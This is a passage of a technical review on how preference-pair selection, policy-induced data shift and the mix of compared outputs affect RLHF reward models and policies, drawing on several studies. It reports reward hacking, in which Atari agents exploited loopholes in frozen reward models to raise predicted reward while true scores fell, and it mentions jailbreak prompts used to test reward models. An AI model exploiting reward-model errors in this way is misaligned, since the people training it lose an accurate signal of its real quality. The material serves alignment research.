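The other four rules don't estimate uncertainty. Random selection takes any two answers. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random answers, then pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen, which follows Geng and colleagues, uses no labels. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and always treats the larger model's answer as the better one.

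| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average score gap in the pairs | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
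| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The policy's gain is the change in its average score on four benchmarks, which started at 0.506. The reward model's gain is the change in its RewardBench 2 score, which started at 0.290. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for policies or 0.02 for reward models.

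All four rules with gaps above 1.6 between the scores of preferred and rejected answers produced far better policies than the five with gaps below 1. Double Thompson sampling's preferred answers scored higher than those from DRTS (4.86 against 4.75 on the judge's scale), but its rejected answers scored 4.58, compared with only 1.97 for DRTS. DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to best-versus-worst pairing while using two judgements per prompt instead of 30. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs.

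The average gap of 0.96 for random pairs isn't comparable to the 0.55 at which Geng and colleagues saw gains level off. In their pairings, the smaller model sometimes wrote the better answer, which reduced the average gap. Here the judge put the better answer first in almost every pair, which makes the gap look larger. The two teams also used different judges.

### How firm these gains are

Much of the policies' gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a chat test on which scores changed far more than on the others. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random selection, so DRTS's advantage shrinks but remains. The advantage also held on three other collections of prompts.

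The advantage for reward models is doubtful. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each uncertainty-based rule and kept the settings with the best final benchmark scores, which tends to inflate the reported gains. When they ran two of the rules five times each, the reward model's average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection. The policy's average gain fell less, to 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

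The gains also depend on which models supply the answers. With only the 15 largest models, DRTS improved the policy by 0.017, compared with 0.112 for all 30 models in the same test. The 15 smallest gave 0.073, and a mix of the five largest and five smallest gave 0.090. Wide gaps require some bad answers, and a pool sampled from one good policy may contain few of them. This could be another reason why APL did no better than random selection for Oh and colleagues.

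### Why reward models and policies need different pairs

DeltaQwen produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. The rejected answer always came from the same small model, so a reward model could reduce its loss by learning to recognize that model's style, which would not help it judge answers from other models. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety. They infer from the good result for random pairs that reward models need variety more than wide gaps between the two answers.

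InfoMax, by contrast, mostly chose answers from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. The reward model learned about as much from its pairs as from random ones. But the preferred answers averaged only 3.67 out of 5, and the rejected ones half a point less, so the policy had weak examples to learn from and little contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

A team can train its reward model and its policy on different pairs. People can label varied or uncertain pairs to train the reward model. The team can then score the whole pool with that model and train the policy on pairs with wide score gaps. Asghari and colleagues' method works in much this way. Plain DPO has no separate reward model, so it trains the policy directly on the pairs people label.

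The training loss also matters. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the policy test with two alternatives to DPO, called IPO and SimPO. IPO maximizes the chance of beating a fixed policy. SimPO compares the answers' average log-probability per token, so longer answers gain no advantage.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
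| InfoMax | +0.016 | -0.264 | +0.013 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Random selection nearly caught up, but only with large datasets. Repeated runs varied by about 0.011 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, so the final difference from random selection is small for DRTS with SimPO and negligible for DeltaUCB with IPO. DeltaQwen fell behind random selection with both IPO and SimPO. InfoMax with IPO reduced the policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to almost zero.

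### Why double Thompson sampling did well elsewhere

Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, but here it did worse than random selection for both DPO policies and reward models. The two experiments tested different abilities. Dwaracherla and colleagues' reward model had to find the best of 100 answers from one fixed model, and training on comparisons between likely winners helps with that. RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas, and a reward model trained mostly on excellent answers may not recognize bad ones.

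The uncertainty models and response pools also differed. Melikidze and colleagues built their uncertainty model on an existing reward model, and their pool included responses from some of the strongest open models. Double Thompson sampling could therefore pick near-perfect answers early on, and comparing them revealed little. Dwaracherla and colleagues started from a general language model whose heads had not yet been trained on preferences, so the responses the heads scored highest early on were probably of mixed quality.

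They also never trained a policy on their pairs. Liu and colleagues did train one on theirs, and double Thompson sampling did poorly there too. Nobody in these studies ran both kinds of test on the same data, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

### Whether gap-seeking would work with human labellers

Melikidze and colleagues chose an LLM judge because human labels would have been too slow and expensive, and left human annotation to future work. Their judge agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons in AlpacaEval 2. It was also one of the 30 models in the pool, so it scored its own answers, and any preference for its own style would have affected the data.

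Pairs with a wide quality gap might have an even larger advantage with human labellers. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, agreed with each other less often when both summaries came from the same policy than when one was written by a model and the other by a human. The LLM judge gave fractional scores and almost never declared a tie, so it may have been more consistent on close pairs than people would be. If so, replacing it with people would add the most noise to rules that favour close pairs, such as double Thompson sampling.

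But if the better answer is obvious, paying a person to identify it is hard to justify. DeltaQwen used no labels and still produced the best DPO policy on common tasks. People are more useful where model size doesn't reliably predict which answer is better, such as when two competent answers differ in how much they flatter the user or how readily they refuse a request. In the example with four answers, DRTS and DeltaUCB would almost never select X and Y for people to compare.

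Wide gaps also make it harder to tell why labellers preferred an answer. An answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters may be less accurate than one from a model with 32 billion, but also shorter, plainer and worse formatted. People may choose the larger model's answer because it is correct, but DPO strengthens every feature that separates the two, as it did with the headings. A team could limit this by matching pairs on length and layout before sending them to labellers, but that would leave fewer wide-gap pairs to choose from.

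## How the policy's own distribution distorts the data

In many RLHF projects, the policy writes the answers that people label. Data collection then becomes a loop in which the reward model shapes the policy, the policy writes the next answers to be labeled, and those labels train the next reward model. An error in the reward model can therefore steer the policy away from the answers whose labels would have corrected the error.

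Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name auto-induced distributional shift to a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. Their main example is a news recommender that tries to predict clicks. It can become more accurate by making better predictions or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts can be useful, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes. Reinforcement learning usually encourages shift, since a better agent reaches new situations. RLHF is also meant to change what the policy writes, so the shift does harm only when it hides an error or makes one worse.

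### How errors spread or disappear

Casper and colleagues write that when the reward model overrates a feature, the policy uses it more often and it takes up more of the feedback data, while features the reward model underrates disappear from the data. Errors can then accumulate and become difficult to correct once the policy stops writing varied answers. Their paper is a survey and doesn't test this claim, but a small calculation shows when it holds.

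Suppose users send a policy vague requests. The policy guesses what they mean 60% of the time, lists several possible meanings 35% of the time and asks a question 5% of the time. The true rewards are 0 for guessing, 1 for listing and 2 for asking. Training with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.5 gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/0.5}$$

With correct scores, the share of answers that ask a question rises from 5% to 46%. If the reward model wrongly scores asking at -1, the share falls to 0.2%, or about 4 of the next 2,000 answers. The table compares this with an equally large error in the other direction. The last column counts the pairs that compare the misjudged kind of answer with another kind, assuming the 2,000 answers are grouped into 1,000 random pairs.

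| Error in the reward model | Guess | List | Ask | Pairs that test the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 44% | 46% | |
| Asking scores -1 instead of 2 | 19% | 81% | 0.2% | 4 |
| Guessing scores 3 instead of 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 42 |

Guesses that the reward model overrates do become more common, as Casper and colleagues expect, but new labels reveal the error. People would reject the guess in about 34 of the 42 pairs that contain only one, although the reward model predicted that it would win most of them. The other pairs reveal almost nothing about the error because nearly all of them compare two guesses. If the policy always guessed, new labels would no longer reveal the error.

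The questions that the reward model underrates appear in four labeled pairs, a tenth as many. The reward model gave the question roughly a 15% chance of being preferred in each pair, but people would prefer it in about three of the four. Those three surprising labels would start to correct a reward model that kept a separate score for each kind of answer, but a neural network that trains on them along with 997 others may treat them as noise. Underrated answers can therefore recover only if a few labels outweigh the rest of the data.

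With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the same error would reduce the share of questions to about 3 in 10 billion, making even that chance negligible.

Repeated rounds can have a similar effect. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 again, and the team makes the new policy the reference for another round before anyone corrects the error. The share of questions falls to 0.005%, and 2,000 new answers would include no questions 91% of the time. If the team corrected the reward model before the second round, training would start from a policy that asks questions 0.2% of the time and would raise that share to only 1.8%. Training from the original policy with the same corrected scores would raise the share to 46%.

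### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

The same asymmetry appears wherever a learner's results determine how much more data it collects. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies it as the "hot stove effect". In his example, an option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Over many repetitions, the average of all the payoffs it has drawn has a mean of -0.14.

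Every draw has an expected payoff of zero, so the bias comes from the unequal sample sizes. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more draws bring the expected average down to 0.17. If they average -1, one more draw brings it up only to -0.67. Sampling the option less after bad results is enough to create the bias, even if the learner never avoids it entirely. Denrell also shows that the bias fades as the number of samples grows, and that it reverses if the learner collects more data after bad results.

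Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result for bandit problems. Suppose two options each succeed half the time. A greedy rule tries both once, then tries the better performer again, choosing a fixed favourite if they tie. Each option's observed success rate then averages 43.75% instead of 50%. The proof also covers optimistic rules and Thompson sampling, so the methods for directed exploration can have this bias too. In simulations, an optimistic rule had a smaller bias than the greedy one because it allowed for the possibility that an option had been unlucky.

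Selection can also bias estimates upwards. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that this happens when an analyst stops collecting data because results look good, or reports on an option because it looks best. The net bias can be positive or negative. A team that looks only at the answers its policy produces most often may therefore find that the reward model overrates them, while it underrates answers the policy has stopped producing.

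These theorems concern averages computed separately for each option. A reward model learns from comparisons, and a label on one answer changes its scores for similar answers. This could make the score of an unsampled answer more or less accurate. The theorems therefore explain why underestimates tend to last, but the sizes of the biases don't carry over to RLHF.

### Outputs too rare to label

Some outputs are missing from the data even if the reward model has made no mistake about them. Suppose a policy fails in a particular way once in every 100,000 answers. A sample of 20,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing no example of the failure. A team would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. A product that gives ten million answers a day would fail this way about 100 times daily.

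Generating more candidates helps only if the team can recognize the failure. With sixteen answers to each of 20,000 prompts, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 320,000 answers contains the failure. But if labellers see only two randomly chosen answers per prompt, the chance that they see the failure at all is 33%. To improve on this, a selection rule would have to pick out the failure, and uncertainty estimates can't do this reliably if the reward model is confidently wrong about it.

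Training can also make a rare output common. Suppose a failure appears in 1 of every 100,000 answers, and the reward model scores it one point higher than every other answer. Training raises its frequency to about 7 in 100,000 with $\beta = 0.5$, and to 18% with $\beta = 0.1$.

### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization happens when a policy trains against a reward model's errors for so long that its predicted reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. An early example is the Pong agents that trained only on early labels and rallied without ever scoring. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the change in the situations an agent meets as it learns. In Pong, beginners lose most points, so early clips probably contain many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim for. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, though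 their evidence comes from only a few runs per task.

Before an Atari agent began to learn, Christiano and colleagues trained its reward model on clips of random play, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. They then requested labels at a steadily falling rate, which gave the reward model a good start and still let it adapt. Human contractors did not keep to this schedule. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the uneven labelling may have concentrated the data on a narrow range of situations, and may partly explain why human labels sometimes worked only as well as 40% fewer simulated ones.

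Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when labelling stops. They took reward models from successful Atari runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models kept learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents found loopholes that greatly increased the predicted reward while the true score fell.

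Continued labelling closed such loopholes, because once an agent exploited one often enough, the behaviour appeared in the labelled clips and the reward model learned to score it lower. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily, especially with noisy labels, but agents kept exploiting loopholes only when the reward model was frozen. This result supports the calculation for overrated guesses, in which the guesses also became visible by becoming common. It doesn't show that labelling brings back good behaviour that an agent has dropped. Most of the labels came from a program that knew the true score, so the result also doesn't show whether people would notice a subtler loophole.

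### Fresh answers without fresh labels

Language models also overoptimize. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured this with a design that they adapted from Gao and colleagues. A model with 11 billion parameters took the place of human judges:

1. The large model learned from an existing set of human comparisons, then relabelled that set. Its preferences counted as the truth from then on.
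2. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs.
3. For online training, a preference model of the same size learned from those pairs. The policy then wrote new answers throughout training, and this preference model labelled them.
4. The large model judged how often each policy's answers beat those of a fixed, strong policy.

"Online" here means that the answers are new. The preference model gets no more labels from the judge, so both kinds of training depend on the same original labels.

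On all four datasets, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Online training reached a higher peak each time and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Tang and colleagues pooled results from many settings for offline training but used only one setting for online training, so the comparison, if anything, favoured offline training.

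The preference model's accuracy fell during online training, as the policy's answers became less like the original pairs. Fresh answers therefore delayed overoptimization, but preventing it would have required new labels from the judge.

To find the cause of the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. The shuffled data contained the same answers and labels, but it brought little improvement on three of the four datasets and closed most of the gap only on Chatbot Arena conversations. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that answers from a slightly older policy are good enough. Collecting labels in short rounds may therefore keep much of the benefit of continuous collection.

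Better answers didn't close the gap either. Offline training improved the starting policy only slightly when both answers in each pair came from a fully trained online policy and the large model labelled them. It worked better when the answers resembled what the starting policy would write. The quality of the answers seems to matter less here than how similar they are to what the policy being trained would write.

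The experiments also show why accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor test of a policy. When used as classifiers, policies trained offline picked the preferred answer in 60 to 70% of the original pairs, while policies trained online did so in slightly under half. Yet the online policies wrote better answers. All these experiments used small, older models, and a model judged the answers.

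### What coverage requires

Coverage describes how far the labelled data include the kinds of output that a trained policy, or a better one, would produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the smallest number $C$ for which

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

holds for all prompts and outputs, where the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ generated the labelled answers. Global coverage requires this for every possible policy. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

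Song and colleagues prove that if the learned reward has an average squared error of $\epsilon$ on the labelled answers, the trained policy's shortfall is at most of the order of $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient. The bound holds for DPO under global coverage and for reinforcement learning under local coverage. The local $C$ is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller, so reinforcement learning has the better guarantee.

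The difference arises because the DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two labelled answers, so training can halve both probabilities without changing the loss. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Song and colleagues construct a case with three answers, one of which the reference policy never gives. If DPO underestimates the reward of each of the other two by 0.01, and $\beta = 0.1$, the unlabelled answer still ends up with about 10% of the probability.

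Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so it encounters such answers and applies the KL penalty to them. If the learned rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$, the final KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. This limits the average drift, but $C$ can still be very large, because a policy can make one rare answer far more common while staying close to the reference on average. Real language models give every possible text some probability, so strictly there is no answer that the reference never gives.

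Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding one term to DPO. Their method, HyPO, samples unlabelled answers from the current policy and penalizes their divergence from the reference. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge and three runs per result, it gave:

| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
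| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO used no extra labels, so part of the benefit of online training seems to come from checking what the policy currently generates. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

The finding that shuffled data rarely help is compatible with the coverage explanation. Saved answers cover the kinds of outputs that the online policy produced. A policy that trains on them in a different order may start producing other kinds, and offline training provides no way to detect this.

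A policy can also improve on its data when the data doesn't cover every kind of answer. Suppose people prefer medium-length answers to long ones, and nobody has compared short ones. If the policy treats length as a single feature, DPO may lower the probability of both medium and long answers and raise that of short ones. Song and colleagues show with a similar linear example that this can lead to the best answer. This works only if the trend continues beyond the data, which here means that people prefer short answers to medium ones. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, the model that filled its answers with headings had extended a trend too far.

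### Loss of variety

Training on a reward usually makes a policy's answers less varied. Casper and colleagues attribute this partly to reinforcement learning favouring the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, whereas pretraining trains a model to match the range of text in its data. They cite OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated when answering questions, and a study in which models expressed a narrow range of political views after RLHF. This evidence dates from 2023 or earlier.

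Small scoring errors can cause the loss. Suppose two answers are equally good and the policy gives each half the time. If the reward model scores one of them half a point higher, training with $\beta = 0.1$ leaves the other with 0.7% of the probability.

Less variety also makes random pairs less informative. In the example of vague requests, two answers from the starting policy are of different kinds 51% of the time. After training with a reward model that underrates questions, this falls to 31%. With correct scores it would have risen to 59%, so training doesn't always reduce variety. When it does, more of the comparisons the team pays for are between answers of the same kind.

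Whether the loss of diversity is harmful depends on the task. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. Saying "probably" every time is better than saying "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth time. But sometimes people want varied outputs, such as a balance of men and women among invented characters, and no single best answer can provide that.

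Human labellers can also narrow an agent's behaviour by accident. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, apparently to encourage exploration. The agents instead became stuck in repetitive, unproductive behaviour.

### When on-policy data do not help

The current policy is a poor source of answers if it has already stopped giving the best kind. In our example, the ideal policy responds to vague requests with a question 46% of the time. That is about 9 times the starting policy's rate and about 220 times the rate after training on the wrong scores. Sampling the next 2,000 answers from the starting policy would provide about 100 questions, compared with 4 from the current policy. Older, off-policy data would therefore cover the ideal policy much better here.

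Some recent policies have also improved without any labelled answers of their own. In 2025, Geng and colleagues built preference pairs from the answers of two small Qwen models, and these pairs worked as well as the original data for training Tülu 3. Melikidze and colleagues improved a policy in 2026 with answers from 30 other models. On-policy answers with equally good labels might still have done as well or better. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues found a large advantage for online training with a simulated labeller.

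The successful off-policy pairs fit Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training gained little when both answers came from a much better policy. Two of Geng and colleagues' pairings with answers from a far larger model made the policy worse. Pairs from other models may work best when at least one answer is about as good as the policy's own.

Frequent labelling of the policy's latest answers exposes overrated ones only if the labeller can tell what is wrong with them. In some of Oh and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a weak judge saw the latest answers in every round and kept rewarding them while accuracy on standard tests fell.

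## How the mix of compared outputs changes the reward that is learned

Even with careful labellers and unlimited labels, the choice of outputs to compare can change which answers the reward model ranks highest. The exception is when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can represent the true rewards. In that case, choosing pairs by their content affects only how quickly the fitted rewards become precise.

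### Why the mix is harmless when the model is correct

Take one pair of outputs. Let $P$ be the share of people who prefer the first output, and let $d$ be its lead in fitted reward. The average loss on this pair is

$$-P\log\sigma(d)-(1-P)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=P$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $P$ equals $\sigma$ of the true reward gap, so the true rewards minimize the loss on every pair at once. Labelling some pairs more often gives them more weight in the total, but the total still has its minimum at the true rewards.

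Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer the first to the second 73% of the time, the second to the third 73% of the time, and the first to the third 88% of the time. A team could spend 90% of its labels on any one of these pairs and still learn the correct reward gaps with enough labels, though the gaps for rarely compared pairs would take longer to learn. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, state that for a single annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons of every pair grows.

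The labelled pairs must link all the outputs, because comparing A with B and C with D does not show how B compares with C. The choice of which pairs to keep must also not depend on their labels. Anthropic's 2022 filter, which dropped the weakest preferences, breaks this condition. If the true reward gap between two outputs is 1, about 73% of labels favour the better output. If a filter drops a quarter of these correct labels and half of the incorrect ones, 80% of the remaining labels are correct, and the fitted gap rises to 1.4.

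### Fitting one reward to people who disagree

Suppose that half of the annotators rate output A 4 points above output B, the other half rate it 1 point below, and each annotator chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. A wins 62.5% of the comparisons, so its lead in the fitted reward is 0.5 points, although its average lead across annotators is 1.5. If the first group rated A 10 points above B instead of 4, the average lead would triple to 4.5, but A's win rate would rise only to 63.4%.

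Procaccia and colleagues prove that any algorithm's estimate of the average reward can have an arbitrarily large error, even with only two annotators, two outputs and unlimited comparisons.

With only two outputs, the mix of comparisons doesn't change the learned reward, because there is only one difference in reward to fit. With three or more, people's combined choices may not match any set of rewards. The reward model then can't fit every comparison exactly, and the most common comparisons have the most influence on the rewards it learns.

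To see what compromise it reaches, suppose a team draws both outputs in each pair independently, and output $y$ makes up a share $p(y)$ of the samples. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The loss is

$$L(r)=-\sum_{y,z}p(y)\,p(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_z p(z)\,P(y\succ z)=\sum_z p(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

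The left side is the average win rate of $y$ against the sampled outputs, with ties counting as half a win. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. This prediction is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every output, so an output with a higher average win rate must have a higher fitted reward.

The fitted rewards therefore rank outputs by a weighted version of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each output any score. When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the two sides of the equation are equal for each opponent $z$ separately, so the shares $p(z)$ don't affect the fitted rewards.

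### An example with three outputs

Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. If C makes up a share $c$ of the samples, B's average win rate minus A's is

$$-0.1(1-c)+0.4c=0.5c-0.1$$

B therefore ranks first whenever C makes up more than 20% of the samples, regardless of how A and B split the rest. The table uses an equal split.

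| Share of C | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | B's lead over A in fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | -0.21 |
| 20% | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| 33% | 57% | 63% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 0.76 |

People's preferences are the same in every row. More copies of C raise B's learned reward relative to A's because everyone prefers B to C, while 40% of people prefer C to A. The effect on the policy can be large. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward lead of 0.31 multiplies B's odds against A by about 21.

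Training the policy can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the policy starts by producing A, B and C equally often. The first reward model puts B first, and training with $\beta=0.5$ raises B to 63% of answers and cuts C to 3%. A new reward model fitted only to comparisons between the new answers puts A first, even though the annotators answered consistently.

Most active selection rules choose the two outputs of a pair together, so different outputs are compared with different alternatives, and the ranking by average win rate no longer holds. B ranks first if the team labels only comparisons with C, while A ranks first if it labels only comparisons with B.

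### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include disagreement between people, a labeller's mood, and different instructions to different labellers.

They prove that the fitted rewards rank outputs by their unweighted Borda count if the team picks pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited data and lets each output have any reward. They also explain that an output's Borda count is its average percentile among the compared outputs across people's rankings. In the three-output example, adding copies of C raises B's percentile for everyone, but raises A's only for the 60% who prefer A to C.

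Percentiles don't record how much an output matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Outputs that mention the grants lose most comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention them less, although a minority of users need that information badly.

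In some conditions the learned reward ranks outputs by average utility, for example when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every output. But no method can recover this ranking from comparisons in every case. The learned reward can get it wrong even when, in every pair, most people prefer the output with the higher average utility.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each output instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

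| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of the reward distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the model scores each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution, which penalizes answers that one group of labels favours and the other opposes. Without this penalty, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, so the gain came from using the predicted disagreement to avoid risky answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models, so the effect on a trained policy is unknown.

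### Near-duplicate answers

A team may change the mix unintentionally because a model words one answer in several ways. Suppose a pool contains three versions of answer A, two of B and one of C. C makes up 17% of the pool, and at that share the learned reward ranks A first. Adding one paraphrase of C raises its share to 29%, and the learned reward then ranks B first.

Voting theorists call such duplicates clones. Procaccia and colleagues define a reward-fitting method as robust to approximate clones if adding an output very similar to an existing one barely changes any reward. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large rewards is not robust, even when the data record everyone's preferences exactly. A version that gives less weight to outputs with many similar outputs is robust if each annotator's rewards for similar outputs are similar.

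Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who placed different importance on food, art and romance. Without added clones, the reward model gave the highest average reward to descriptions of romance, but adding clones shifted the highest average to descriptions of art. The researchers caution that the experiment shows how clones can cause problems but doesn't measure how often they do. Ordinary answers to the same prompt may not fall into such distinct groups.

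### Reward models that cannot represent the preference

The mix can matter even when everyone shares the same preferences, if the reward model is too simple. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for a short answer, 2 for a medium one and 1 for a long one, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step in length. The team compares short answers with medium ones, and medium answers with long ones. People usually choose the longer answer in the first kind of comparison and the shorter answer in the second, so the mix determines whether the model learns to reward or penalize length. If fewer than about 38% of the comparisons are between short and medium answers, the model learns to give short answers a higher reward than medium ones, although people choose the medium answer 88% of the time.

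Comparing every pair doesn't always prevent such mistakes. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are linear in fixed features, like the linear heads on frozen language models. With the Bradley-Terry loss and many others, the fitted reward can rank one output above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The fit must use the same weights for all comparisons, so it may get a unanimous one wrong to predict others better. A larger neural network can represent more preferences, but later work found similar failures in some richer classes of model.

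### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost by fitting one reward to people with different preferences. Each person assigns every output a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta(u(y)-u(z))\big)$. A higher $\eta$ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited labels.

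They prove that some loss is unavoidable. With one comparison per person and many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

If people choose an output they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is 2.34. If the policy can move any distance from its reference, standard RLHF has a distortion of at most $D^2$, about 5.5 here. This limit holds for any mix of outputs, as long as the team draws the two outputs independently.

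The guarantee no longer holds when the policy must stay near a reference policy that rarely produces the outputs in the comparisons. Suppose 96% of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. When people compare A and B, they choose A about 69% of the time. But B beats C slightly more often than A beats C (4.9% against 4.4%), because the 4% strongly prefer B. If C makes up more than about 97% of the samples, the fitted reward is higher for B than for A.

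This does no harm if the policy can switch to C. But if the reference policy almost never writes C, the KL penalty limits the policy to A and B, and training moves it to B, whose average utility is 0.04, compared with 0.19 for A. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of utility loss can grow exponentially with $\eta$. Their construction needs a very lopsided mix, but milder mismatches are common because many teams label answers from models other than the one they train. How large the distortion can get when the mix matches the reference policy is still an open question.

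Gölz and colleagues prove that when the two outputs of a pair are chosen jointly, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $\eta$. The guarantee for independent samples therefore doesn't cover uncertainty sampling or gap-seeking rules. But the proof concerns the worst possible rule and population, so it doesn't show that these rules cause much distortion in practice.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not fitting a reward. It uses the preference between each pair of outputs directly, and looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest rival. In the first example, A beats both B and C, so this method chooses A whatever their shares. Its distortion never exceeds $D$ for any mix that gives every pair some chance of selection. This guarantee assumes accurate win rates for all pairs, including those people rarely compare. *Jackpot! Alignment as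 a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for the same principle, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

### When similar candidates hide differences between people

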